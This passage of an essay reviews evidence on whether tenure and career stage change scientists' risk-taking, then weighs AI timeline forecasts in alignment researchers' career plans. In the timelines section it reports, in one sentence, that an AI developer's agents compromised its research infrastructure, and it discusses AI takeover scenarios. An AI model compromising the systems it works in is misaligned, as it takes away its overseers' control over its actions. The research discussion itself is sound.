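In this example, however, the whole drop comes at once, so selection alone can't explain why economists' homeruns kept declining from the second year to the tenth. Explaining that also requires a slower cause, such as fading effort or an old line of research running out of good problems.

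Tripodi and colleagues found some evidence that professors' older lines of research run out. Among the roughly 5,000 professors who began a new topic after tenure, papers on the old topic were hits most often before tenure and much less often afterward. After tenure, papers on the new topic were hits more often than papers on the old one, although they were also more novel. If bold new work had lowered the hit rate, the new topics should have done worse. The comparison favors new topics, though, because it leaves out new directions that produced no papers, and the method assigns no topic to a paper that shares no references with the professor's other papers.

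*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, gives a reason to expect the reverse. It examined millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work falls steeply the further a researcher moves from earlier work. Two members of that team also worked on the tenure study. The results may be compatible if the new topics that survive are mostly close to the old ones. A pivot penalty would also lower the hit rate without any change in appetite for risk, because a researcher who doesn't know a new field well can fail at a project that would be safe for its specialists.

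### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing data are records of projects that never became papers. If professors take more risks after tenure, they should abandon more projects and have a few successes larger than any they had before. If they work less, they should start fewer projects and spend fewer hours on each. Researchers would be able to tell these explanations apart using grant proposals, laboratory notebooks and time diaries, but not publication databases.

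To measure selection, researchers need tenure dates that move for reasons unrelated to success, as when a university gives some assistant professors an extra year before the decision for a reason such as family leave. Their peak should come a year later if they work toward the date, but its timing should follow their successes if it only reflects who had already succeeded.

A loss of security among people who already have tenure would be an even better test, because they would have been selected years before. *Tenured Auburn Faculty Must Undergo Review Every 6 Years* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that the trustees of Auburn University in Alabama approved regular reviews of tenured professors in November 2026. If security had made these professors bolder, their new projects should become more conventional than those of similar professors elsewhere, whereas if it had made them idle, their output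 should rise. One university is a small sample, and the effect will depend on the consequences of a bad review.

Evidence from corporate inventors goes against the idea that a safety net encourages exploration. American states adopted laws against wrongful dismissal at different times between 1980 and 1999. In *The Paradox of Inventors' Job Security*, Wehrheim, Melero and Palomeras compared inventors' patents before and after their states adopted these laws with patents from states that had not adopted them at the time. Greater security led inventors to rely more on their own firm's technology, and their inventions became less novel, though more valuable to the employer. The researchers' explanation is that inventors who expect to stay at a firm have more reason to build knowledge that is useful only there. Professors can more easily take their knowledge to another university, so the effect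 may be weaker in academia, but security could still encourage them to specialize.

Studies of academics tend to suggest the opposite. In *Academic tenure, risk-taking and the diversification of scientific research*, Franzoni and Rossi followed 562 scientists for 15 years and found that they spread their work over more topics when they had tenure. This is a correlation, and working on several topics can reduce risk. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes work by Veugelers and colleagues, who found that early-career winners of European Research Council grants were more likely than unsuccessful applicants to do risky research afterward, but that advanced researchers who won were not. If the grants caused the difference, the money and time they provided changed the choices of early-career researchers, who had the least of both.

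### How the predictions did

| Model | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Job matching over a whole career | Exploration fades gradually, with no change at tenure | Novelty rose slightly, and most professors added a topic |
| Job matching with a horizon that ends at the contract | Exploration jumps at tenure | Novelty rose slightly, without a visible jump |
| Human capital | Output rises, peaks and declines smoothly with experience | Output broke at the tenure year, and declined in only five disciplines |
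| Hidden effort, with a secure salary | More risk and less effort, so fewer but better papers | More novelty, fewer papers in some fields, and fewer hits |
| Hiring bar | Candidates just above the bar avoid risk until they have cleared it | Professors' publication rates were most alike the year before tenure, then diverged |
| Reputation for quick learning | Boldness early, conservatism later | Novelty rose, and economists showed no clear change |

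The models in which job security matters did best. Unlike the models of human capital and of job matching over a whole career, they predicted a change at tenure. The narrowing and widening of differences between professors is also consistent with people aiming for a bar and then no longer aiming for it. But the sharp break in the number of papers shows only that professors respond to the incentive to publish, not that they had been putting off long shots. The prediction that matters most for Tomas, a clear rise in risk-taking once the job is safe, has only weak support.

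Miller's model did better than the table suggests. It did not predict that scientists would stay with one line of research after it stopped producing results, and professors behaved much as the model recommends when they kept their old topics and added new ones as returns declined. The human capital models explain why a professor's time is valuable just after tenure, when she is publishing near her peak, but they were not built to predict how she would use it.

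Novelty rises only slightly after tenure, perhaps partly because tenure comes too late to change much. Probation rewards scientists who are good at choosing projects that finish on time. Those who would have preferred riskier projects may have been denied tenure or left before the decision, and those who remain have spent years building a laboratory, a reputation and collaborations around safer work. If so, studies of tenured professors understate how much risk newcomers would take if given the same security at the start.

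## How exploration changes over observed careers

The tenure studies follow professors for ten to fifteen years around the tenure decision. Researchers can use publication databases to follow whole careers and see whether scientists explore most at the start, as Miller's model predicts, or later. The answer depends on how they measure exploration, because some measures rise over a career while others fall.

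### What the measures capture

| Measure | What researchers count | Why it can miss risk |
|---|---|---|
| Topic switching | How often a scientist publishes on a topic that is new to her | The new topic may be a crowded one with many easy problems |
| Distance between topics | How rarely other papers combine her old topics with her new one | A distant field may need exactly the skill she already has |
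| Novel combinations | How rarely earlier papers drew on the same sources together | Joining two reliable methods can be a safe way to get a paper |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite her paper without the work it built on | The result depends on what other people do afterward |
| Citation hits | Whether a paper is among the most cited of its field and year | A safe paper on a popular topic can be a hit |

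All five measures are based on published papers, so none of them would capture a failed attempt at the deception test. They can also miss risks that pay off, such as James Allison's years of persistence with one approach to cancer, which would not count as exploration.

The disruption index matters most here, because the best-known result about aging scientists relies on it. To calculate it, researchers collect all the later papers that cite a given paper or anything in its reference list. Then

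D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. D can range from −1 to 1. If 30 later papers cite the paper alone, 10 cite both and 60 cite only its references, D is 0.2.

A paper can rank high on this index without overturning anything. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) covers 41 million articles from 1965 to 2020, and a score above 0.02 puts an article in the top 5 percent. A paper would reach that level if 23 later papers cited it but none of its references, 20 cited both it and at least one of them, and 57 cited only its references.

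### Older scientists combine more and disrupt less

*Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation* (Cui, Lin, Wu and Evans, *Science*, May 2026) covers 12.5 million scientists from many fields who published between 1960 and 2020 and had at least three publications each. It measures academic age from a scientist's first publication, novelty by how far a paper drew on previously unconnected areas, and disruption by the pattern of later citations. This account of the design comes from *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026).

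As scientists' careers advance, their work becomes more novel but less disruptive. The average age of their references also rises by about one month per career year, or about two and a half years over a 30-year career. The paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before their own first publication, according to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site.

Cui and colleagues attribute both trends to scientists' attachment to familiar work. A scientist who knows a body of work well notices new connections within it but finds it harder to replace. Other causes could produce the same pattern. Steimer notes that running a laboratory and reviewing others' work leave less time for reading. Evans also points to outside pressure, comparing famous scholars to aging musicians whose fans want the old hits.

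Cui and colleagues looked at citation patterns within research groups and compared preprints, which scientists post before peer review, with the published papers. They found that senior colleagues and reviewers push younger authors toward older references. Some of the caution in a young scientist's record may therefore come from other people.

Part of the fall in disruption could reflect calendar time rather than age, which Hall and colleagues also could not cleanly separate in publication counts. Reference lists have grown longer, so papers citing a scientist's late work are more likely to cite its sources too. In the example above, suppose that longer lists led 10 of the 30 papers that cited the work alone to add one of its references. D would fall from 0.2 to zero with no change in the work itself. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index as a measure of innovation in *The disruption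 index does not measure scientific innovation*, and they cite a 2024 paper on this bias by Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli.

*Innovation by Displacement* reports that the number of highly disruptive papers (scores above 0.3) stayed stable from 1965 to 2020. Scientists were publishing far more papers by the end of that period, so the chance that any one paper would be highly disruptive fell for authors of every age.

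Besides citations, Cui and colleagues used the text of papers, peer reviews and natural experiments, including the end of mandatory retirement at 70 for American professors in 1994, which sped up the aging of American science. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025), a separate analysis of 12.9 million papers from 1945 to 2015, also found that disruption scores fall with academic age, but it suggests that the scores mostly measure something other than the ability to produce foundational work. The decline in scores therefore looks solid, but its meaning is disputed.

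The decline is not equally steep for everyone. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, a paper that shares two authors with the *Science* study, separated scientists who keep entering new fields from those who stay in a few. They assumed that the number of fields a scientist has worked in, F, grows with her number of papers, N, according to

F ∼ N^β

The exponent β was 0.72 for Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, which means that each time his number of papers doubled, the number of fields he had worked in grew by about 65 percent. For Giovanni Abbiendi, a physicist with a long record in a few fields, β was 0.23 and the increase was about 17 percent.

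Lin and colleagues then took 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years and calculated the chance that a paper would be among the 5 percent most disruptive. The chance fell with career age in every group, but it was always higher for generalists, the quarter of scientists with the highest β, than for specialists, the quarter with the lowest. Late in their careers, generalists were about as likely to write a disruptive paper as specialists were at the start of theirs. Generalists also relied less on the literature of their training and published fewer papers a year.

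This gives some support for measuring career stage by experience in a line of work rather than by age, since each move makes a veteran a newcomer again. The evidence is indirect, however, because β describes the whole career. Scientists who did disruptive work early may have gained the freedom to move later, in which case the disruption would have led to the moves.

Older scientists' disruptive work also seems to last longer. In October 2026, An Zeng of Beijing Normal University and colleagues published a study of about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than 40 years. According to 王 (2026), *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, a news report in *China Science Daily*, they selected highly disruptive papers and then checked whether later work displaced them. The chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell over a career, but the chance of writing one that stayed disruptive rose from about 1 percent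 at the start to about 2.2 percent after 40 years. If both figures are shares of all papers, the proportion of disruptive work that lasts must have more than doubled.

Physics World's *Experienced scientists produce more persistently disruptive research, finds study* (2026) presented the result as challenging the idea that scientists become less innovative with age. Kenneth Huang of the National University of Singapore warned against reading it as evidence that senior scientists are more innovative overall. Zeng and colleagues themselves suggest that established scientists attract more citations, press coverage and funding, which would help their papers keep their place in the citation record regardless of the quality of the ideas.

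Balazs Aczel of Eötvös Loránd University pointed out that a list of authors does not show who had the idea for a paper, which is a problem for every study in this area. For example, a young researcher with a disruptive idea may invite a senior one to sign the paper. Baten (2025) found that teams with more first-time authors produce more disruptive work, across disciplines, periods and team sizes. This could be because the newcomers brought the ideas, or because senior scientists recruited students to start something new.

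### Weaker researchers leave

Comparing young scientists with old ones means comparing everyone who started with only those who stayed. Suppose ten scientists begin together. Five average 40 citations per paper and the other five average 15, so the group averages 27.5. Twenty years later, the weaker five have left research and the stronger five average 30. The group's average has risen by 2.5 citations, even though the remaining scientists' own average has fallen by a quarter.

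This effect is called selective attrition, and Yu and colleagues showed how much it matters in biomedicine. When they compared papers by different authors, quality, measured by citations, rose and then fell over a career. When they compared papers by the same author in the same position on the author list, quality declined from the beginning. Papers by the youngest first authors received 19 more citations than papers by the oldest, or 65 percent of the average paper's citations. For last authors the difference was 14 citations, or 48 percent.

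The same correction helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Few Nobel laureates leave research, so researchers who studied them were following a fairly stable group and tended to find early peaks. In Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers*, the economist Bruce Weinberg, one of Yu's coauthors, adds that people may also leave for reasons unrelated to their ability to innovate. For example, women and members of underrepresented minorities may not have had the opportunities they needed to succeed.

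A scientist's average citations can decline even if her own ability has not, because heads of laboratories co-author papers with many students, some of whom are weaker than their earlier collaborators. Yu and colleagues adjusted for who the first author was and how many papers a scientist published, and the decline remained. They concluded that mentoring alone cannot explain it.

They also found that the quality of a researcher's best work changes little over a career, even though average quality falls. One possible explanation is that established scientists write more papers, and the best of many tends to be better than the best of a few. If paper quality follows a bell curve, the best of 20 papers is on average about a third of a standard deviation better than the best of ten. A scientist who went from writing ten papers to writing 20 could therefore see her average quality fall by that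 much and still produce equally good best papers. The best paper is a better guide than the average one for long shots, which matter only when they succeed.

Selective attrition could also affect the *Science* result. If scientists who seldom combine ideas in new ways are more likely to leave research, the average novelty of those who remain will rise even if nobody changes. Yu and colleagues compared biomedical researchers with their younger selves and found that they used fewer new concepts and drew on a narrower range of fields as they aged. This doesn't directly contradict the *Science* result, because a narrow reference list can still contain an unusual pairing, but it casts some doubt on whether individual scientists become more exploratory with age.

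Attrition cannot explain the fall in disruption that Lin and colleagues found, because every scientist in that comparison had a career of at least 40 years. But the sample therefore leaves out anyone whose career ended early because a risky project failed.

### Exploring, then narrowing

Neither disruption nor average citations show whether exploring benefits the scientist who does it. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) addressed this question in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* by studying hot streaks, periods in which a person produces several of her most successful works close together. Their data covered 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. They measured scientists' success by each paper's citations over ten years.

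To find a scientist's topics, they linked those of her papers that cited the same sources and looked for clusters. They then calculated how evenly she had divided her work among the topics:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … ) / log n

Here p₁ is the share of her papers on one topic, p₂ the share on another, and so on, and n is the number of papers in the period. H, called entropy, is 0 if all the papers are on one topic and 1 if each is on a different topic. Ten papers split evenly between two topics give an H of about 0.3.

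Liu and colleagues compared each real career with versions of it in which the hot streak began at a random point. Before a real streak, H was higher than expected, meaning that people worked on an unusually wide range of topics. Once the streak had begun, H was lower than expected, as they concentrated on a few.

A hot streak was 19.2 percent more likely to begin after a scientist explored and then narrowed her focus than in the randomized careers. The corresponding figures were 20.5 percent for artists and 13.8 percent for directors. These increases are relative, so if 10 in 100 scientists would have begun a streak at a given point by chance, about 12 in 100 did so after exploring and narrowing. When a scientist explored without narrowing afterward, or narrowed without exploring first, a streak was less likely to begin than in the randomized careers.

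Scientists worked in smaller teams than expected before a hot streak and in larger ones during it. The topic they concentrated on was generally not the most recent, the most cited or the most popular of those they had explored. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that scientists compare several possibilities before choosing one.

The sequence closely resembles the career that is optimal in Miller's model. But in that model, a scientist narrows her focus because she has found a good line of research. If the same is true of real careers, narrowing is a sign that exploration has worked, and a scientist who narrowed her focus without having found a good line would gain nothing by it.

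For the same reason, the poor results of people who explored without narrowing do not show that exploring was a mistake. With 30 years left, Miller's scientist should keep only about one line of research in seven. If she tries three lines, she has about a 38 percent chance of finding one worth keeping. The roughly 62 percent of scientists who follow this policy and find none would appear in the data as people who explored for years without success.

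Hot streaks can begin at any point in a career, and when scientists had two, both followed the same pattern of exploration and then concentration. Streaks at the very start of a career are hard to interpret because there are no earlier papers to show whether the scientist had explored. She may have done so as a student, in projects that led to no papers. The study therefore supports exploring before concentrating, but it does not show that the exploration has to come early in life.

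### Small jumps and large ones

A scientist can explore by moving to a neighboring topic or to a distant one. Studies that counted only how often scientists switched topics reached opposite conclusions about whether switching helps. Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, separately measured how often scientists switched and how far they moved.

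Their frequency measure is the share of a scientist's papers that cover at least one area absent from her previous five papers. If six of her 20 papers do so, her score is 0.3. Their distance measure is the average gap between the topics of each paper and those of the previous five. They estimated these gaps from how often other scientists' papers combine the topics. A move from statistics to machine learning is short, while a move from acoustics to lasers is long.

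Yang and colleagues divided each scientist's career at a point in time and used her earlier switching between topics to predict the citations of her later papers. Their main analysis covers 25,245 physicists with at least ten papers each. The most successful group, whom they call conservative adventurers, switched often but stayed close to their previous work. Few scientists followed this pattern, but those who did received up to 19 percent more citations per later paper than other scientists, and the advantage was already present among junior scientists. The results also held for about 62,000 chemists and 1.2 million biomedical researchers.

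In the raw data, scientists who frequently switched topics did worse. The difference disappeared once Yang and colleagues controlled for past success, because scientists who have already done well are less likely to change topic, as Miller's model also implies.

Yang and colleagues also examined people who sharply changed their habits. Those who became conservative adventurers made significant gains. This is better evidence than a comparison between people with different lifelong habits, but someone who suddenly changes how she works may also have a new job, new collaborators or a new grant, any of which could improve her later papers.

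Scientists make smaller jumps between topics early in their careers than they do later. This would follow from Hogg's argument about short contracts. The longer jumps later may also reflect the interests of the scientists' students.

Small early jumps can be consistent with the prediction that newcomers explore more, because a topic's index depends on expected output as well as uncertainty. Suppose a newcomer with 30 years left expects five papers per try from a neighboring topic, with a spread of 1.5, and three papers from a distant topic, with a spread of three. The indices are about 6.6 and 6.2, so she should try the neighboring topic. If she expected 3.5 papers from the distant topic, its index would rise to about 6.7 and she should try it instead. Small jumps can therefore be the best policy even for someone with a long horizon and no fear of losing her job, if distance lowers expected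 output enough. The pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues found suggests that it often does.

A computer simulation shows how the disadvantages of long jumps might build up. In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models play researchers who chose topics, submitted papers, reviewed each other's work and applied for grants over ten simulated years. All began with equal funding and reputation, and any who ran out of money left research.

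| Strategy | Papers accepted | Chance of a high-impact paper | Still active after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to distant topics | 29.8% | 0.62 | 41.1% |
| Move often to nearby topics | 37.2% | 0.84 | About 53% |
| Continue existing lines | 39.2% | 0.81 | About 53% |

The simulated researchers who moved to distant topics were at first more likely than the others to remain active, but less likely later. The numbers depend on the rules that Jin and colleagues wrote and on how the models judged papers, so they are not estimates for real careers. The simulation is more useful for illustrating a form of attrition that Yu and colleagues could not observe directly. If half of a group of scientists made long jumps and the other half made short ones or none, then at these survival rates long jumpers would make up only about 44 percent of those left after ten years. A researcher with records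 of only the survivors would overestimate how safe long jumps are, and could mistake the change in the group's makeup for growing caution.

### What scientists do and what would be best

The career evidence fits the job-matching model best on the order of events, since scientists explore before concentrating, as someone uncertain about her fit should. It gives less support to the idea that scientists explore mainly when young. Novelty rises and jumps get longer with academic age, while hot streaks and the exploration before them can come at any stage. This pattern is closer to Miller's own account, which does not depend on age.

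The human capital models predicted that a researcher's number of papers would rise, peak and decline, and biomedical researchers fit that pattern. But the models don't explain why the average quality of a researcher's papers would fall from the start of her career. That decline weakens the claim that twenty years of experience would make Ruth more likely to succeed at the deception test, though citations to ordinary papers are only indirect evidence of anyone's chances on a long shot.

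Scientists' disruptive early papers and later attachment to old references resemble the careers in Prendergast and Stole's reputation model, in which people begin boldly and become reluctant to change their minds. Evans's comparison with aging musicians also relies on reputation. The resemblance to the model is loose because a paper's disruption score depends on how others cite it, not on how boldly its author chose the project. The shorter jumps of junior scientists are more consistent with models in which an insecure job encourages caution.

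All of these patterns describe choices scientists made under existing rewards. If junior scientists stay close to familiar topics because they would lose their next job after a failure, the pattern reflects those rewards, and a funder who removed the penalty might get better research from work on less familiar topics. If they stay close because they know too little to work well in a distant field, removing the penalty would mostly fund failed projects. Publication records look the same in both cases. An experiment could distinguish them by offering randomly chosen junior scientists protection from the consequences of a failed project and recording every project they began.

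The 19 percent advantage of conservative adventurers is also a poor guide to long shots, because Yang and colleagues averaged the logarithm of each paper's citations, which keeps a few very highly cited papers from dominating the results. Suppose one scientist writes ten papers with 20 citations each, and another writes nine with five citations each and one with 155. Both have 200 citations in total, but on the logarithmic average the second scientist ranks with someone whose papers receive about seven citations each. The method is sensible for comparing ordinary output. Applied to two years on the deception test, though, it would give almost full weight to the nineteen failures in twenty and little to the one success that was the reason to try.

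## How much weight short AI timelines should get in a career plan

Most of the scientists in the publication records could count on having decades to use what they learned, but alignment researchers can't if AI systems may soon be doing AI research themselves. How far a researcher should plan around that possibility depends on how likely it is and how much she could achieve if it happened.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

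OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes strong progress toward the company's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI had already met an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher is also meant to work under human supervision, and for now people at OpenAI still set the research priorities. In the six months before the report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that AI agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

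Some forecasters now expect automation sooner, largely because of one investigation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were a year earlier, and that AI itself explains much of the speedup (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of that evidence, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

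Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks that doubling the pace of progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so a doubling implies that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter about equally, the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. She raises this to roughly ten times because researchers use up the easy ideas faster. If faster progress keeps accelerating research, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

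The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, changed its dates within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo's previous forecast, a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028, had been the earliest in the group.

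Earlier that year, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding, an easier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, still gave automated coding only a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. Anyone who had built a career plan around one of these dates would have needed a new plan within months.

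Other informed people expect a much longer wait. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow range of dates. His median is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. He wrote before METR's report, but his range includes the new forecasts.

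| Source | Event | Forecast or aim |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, by naive extrapolation |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers worth more than the best human team | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Aim of March 2028 |
| Ord, for Forethought, 2026 | AI that transforms the world | Median 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years |
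| Ege Erdil, as Ord reports | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

These rows describe different events, so some of the gap between them would remain even if everyone agreed about the pace of research. The earliest forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September, and Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown too. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. When it later restricted work on its most advanced model, its researchers moved most of the computing power to other models. This suggests that a partial slowdown may delay progress less than people would expect from its announcement.

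These dates are only a rough guide to the deadline that matters to Tomas and Ruth, which could be later or earlier. Human alignment research could continue to affect the outcome after AI systems automate most research, if people still decide which methods to trust. It could also stop mattering before then, because a company needs time to adopt a new method.

### Probability times leverage

Most published advice on timelines and careers uses the rule that a researcher should weight each timeline by its probability multiplied by her leverage, the difference her work would make if that timeline turned out to be true. An unlikely timeline can still deserve most of her attention if she could do far more good in it.

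An older forum post, *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, turns the rule into an exercise. (Argmax means the option with the highest value, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The reader writes down how likely AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, what plan she would follow if she were certain of each date, and how much each plan would reduce the risk of disaster. She then multiplies each plan's risk reduction by the probability of its date and works toward the plan with the highest result.

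This quick exercise can mislead someone who scores each plan only in the year it was designed for. Suppose a researcher assigns the three dates probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent and scores three plans as follows.

| Plan | Impact if 2027 | Impact if 2032 | Impact if 2042 | Average impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve methods companies can use now | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Take a doctorate first | 0 | 9 | 3 | 4.2 |
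| Take a research job that also trains her | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5.4 |

If she compared the specialized plans only at the date each is built for, she would choose the first, at 4.0 against 3.6. The research job has the highest average, although it is not the best plan for any of the dates that carry most of the probability. The post recommends blending plans mainly for people who are averse to risk in their impact, but in this example blending is the better choice even without risk aversion.

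One reply to the post notes that a plan can also improve the estimates in the exercise, by showing the researcher how good she is at the work or how fast the field is moving. The table omits this benefit. Someone who treats a date as certain will see no value in it, but someone who expects her forecast to change within months, as the AI Futures Project's did, should be willing to give up something for it.

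### Forethought's three scenarios

Most arguments about leverage concern how much a person could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also considers how much that reduction would be worth. Preventing a takeover matters more if the future that follows would be good. The note compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

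If automation comes by 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely achieve it. Progress will then be fast, and people will have little time to use controlled AI labor before superintelligence arrives. If it comes by 2035, China or a company that is now behind may lead, but governments and institutions will have had years to get used to AI. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to be ahead, and the final stage will probably be slower.

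The note breaks the value of a future without AI takeover into four chances. Each chance assumes that the events in the rows above it went well. Each cell gives the two authors' separate estimates, labeled "Mia" and "Will", in that order.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as pandemics and war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
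| Power going to people with good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures in how people refine and combine their values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future (the note's totals) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The value in the last row is the product of the four chances. If automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027, the future is worth 1.29 times as much by Mia's figures (0.27/0.21) and 1.54 times as much by Will's. So for the earlier date to offer more leverage, a researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by more than 1.29 points in the 2027 scenario by Mia's figures, or 1.54 by Will's.

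Both authors rate 2045 below 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. Mia's total for 2045 appears to be wrong, since her four probabilities multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting it would lower her ratio of 2035 to 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75 but leave the order unchanged.

The advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes almost entirely from the two rows on values. With the first two rows alone, 2035 would be worth only 4 percent more than 2027 on Mia's figures and 6 percent more on Will's. The rows on values are also the hardest to find evidence for. The authors call several of their numbers "illegible guesses", and one of them felt particularly unsure about the last row. Their estimates of the chance that power goes to people with good enough values differ by a factor of more than three.

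They acknowledge that the result is weak. They had expected longer timelines to have better futures, but after doing the calculation they thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the shortest timeline first. They see the main lesson as conceptual, that a plan should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk. That lesson holds even if the ratio is really 1.0 or 0.8, but the difference between 1.29 and 1.54 is too uncertain to base a career choice on.

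The other half of the calculation, how much risk a person could remove, depends on her skills and resources. Forethought expects a shortage of skilled people if timelines are short, because there would be no time to train new ones. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could probably remove enough extra risk in the 2027 scenario to outweigh the better future in 2035, so they should focus on short timelines. Funders should focus closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, and a longer, slower transition might let them pay for large amounts of AI labor.

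The argument about funders concerns very large sums. A funder deciding whether to support a few dozen alignment researchers can easily spend the money in time, and if those researchers are ready to work, its grants are closer to direct work than to the investments Forethought has in mind.

Readiness matters a lot, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose automation must come in either 2027 or 2035. Ruth could reduce the risk twice as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, because she could start immediately and few others could. Tomas could reduce it only 0.3 times as much in the 2027 scenario, because by 2035 he would be a far better researcher. Ruth should plan for 2027 if she gives it at least a 39 percent chance using Mia's ratio, or 44 percent using Will's. For Tomas, the thresholds are 81 and 84 percent. Switching between Mia's and Will's ratios moves the threshold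 by a few percentage points, while the difference in readiness moves it by about forty.

The ratio applies to work to prevent AI takeover, which includes most alignment research. For work on making the future better if takeover is avoided, such as preventing coups that use AI, the note tentatively favors timelines of ten years or more, because takeover is less likely on those timelines and improvements are therefore more likely to matter.

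### Sprint or study

Junior people have a reason to hope for long timelines. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and gaining influence quickly, so they would be much more senior if automation came in 2040 than in 2028. Students face the sharpest choice between starting work on AI safety now and spending years preparing.

In an online essay, a first-year university student uses numbers in invented units of impact to compare sprinting (learning machine learning full time and trying to contribute to alignment as soon as possible) with staying at university to build foundations and perhaps help the field grow.

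| | Short timeline | Medium timeline | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Study | 0 | 50 | 25 |

Studying still wins if the student is 80 percent confident in the short timeline, by 10 units to 4.4. The two plans break even when the chance of a short timeline, p, satisfies

5p + 2(1 − p) = 50(1 − p)

which gives p = 48/53, or about 91 percent. The student regards that much confidence about anything so uncertain as worrying in itself.

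The result depends almost entirely on the 50, which assumes that a student who prepares properly will achieve 25 times as much in the medium timeline as one who sprints. If studying were worth 10 units there instead, the break-even point would fall to about 62 percent. The 2 may also be too low, because a person who sprints and finds that nothing has happened by 2030 can still go back and study. If that late start were worth 25 units, the break-even point would be 83 percent. Lifland and colleagues' November forecasts could put a student past some of these break-even points, but Ord's would not.

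People who favor working for short timelines similarly argue that this work should come first, because it has to happen now, while work for long timelines can often wait until short timelines have turned out to be wrong. This argument is weaker for work that needs consecutive years, such as founding a research field or training a generation of students, which can't be rushed at the end.

The student's zero for the short timeline is the most disputed number. The post on AGI timelines argues that many newcomers, alarmed by short timelines, drop everything to work on problems they lack the skills and research experience to contribute much to. One commenter on the post thinks people overestimate how long it takes to gain these, noting that a few people had done useful work within their first year and that several highly respected senior researchers had only a few years of experience. The commenter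 concedes that the quick starters generally already had a background in machine learning or AI.

That concession limits the argument to people like Tomas, who is one year past a doctorate. For a school leaver, the zero is probably close to right. The examples also have survivorship bias, as the publication records do, because nobody counted the newcomers who tried for a year and produced nothing useful.

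The same commenter points out that one researcher counts for more in a field of 300 than in one of 1,500. In later timelines, a newcomer would therefore lose influence as the field grows, but gain some as her skill improves. Forethought puts past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies many people in AI safety, at 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, a community would be between two and six times as large after eight years. A newcomer would need to become at least that much more effective to keep her share of the field's influence, which is plausible for someone starting from nothing and much less plausible for Ruth.

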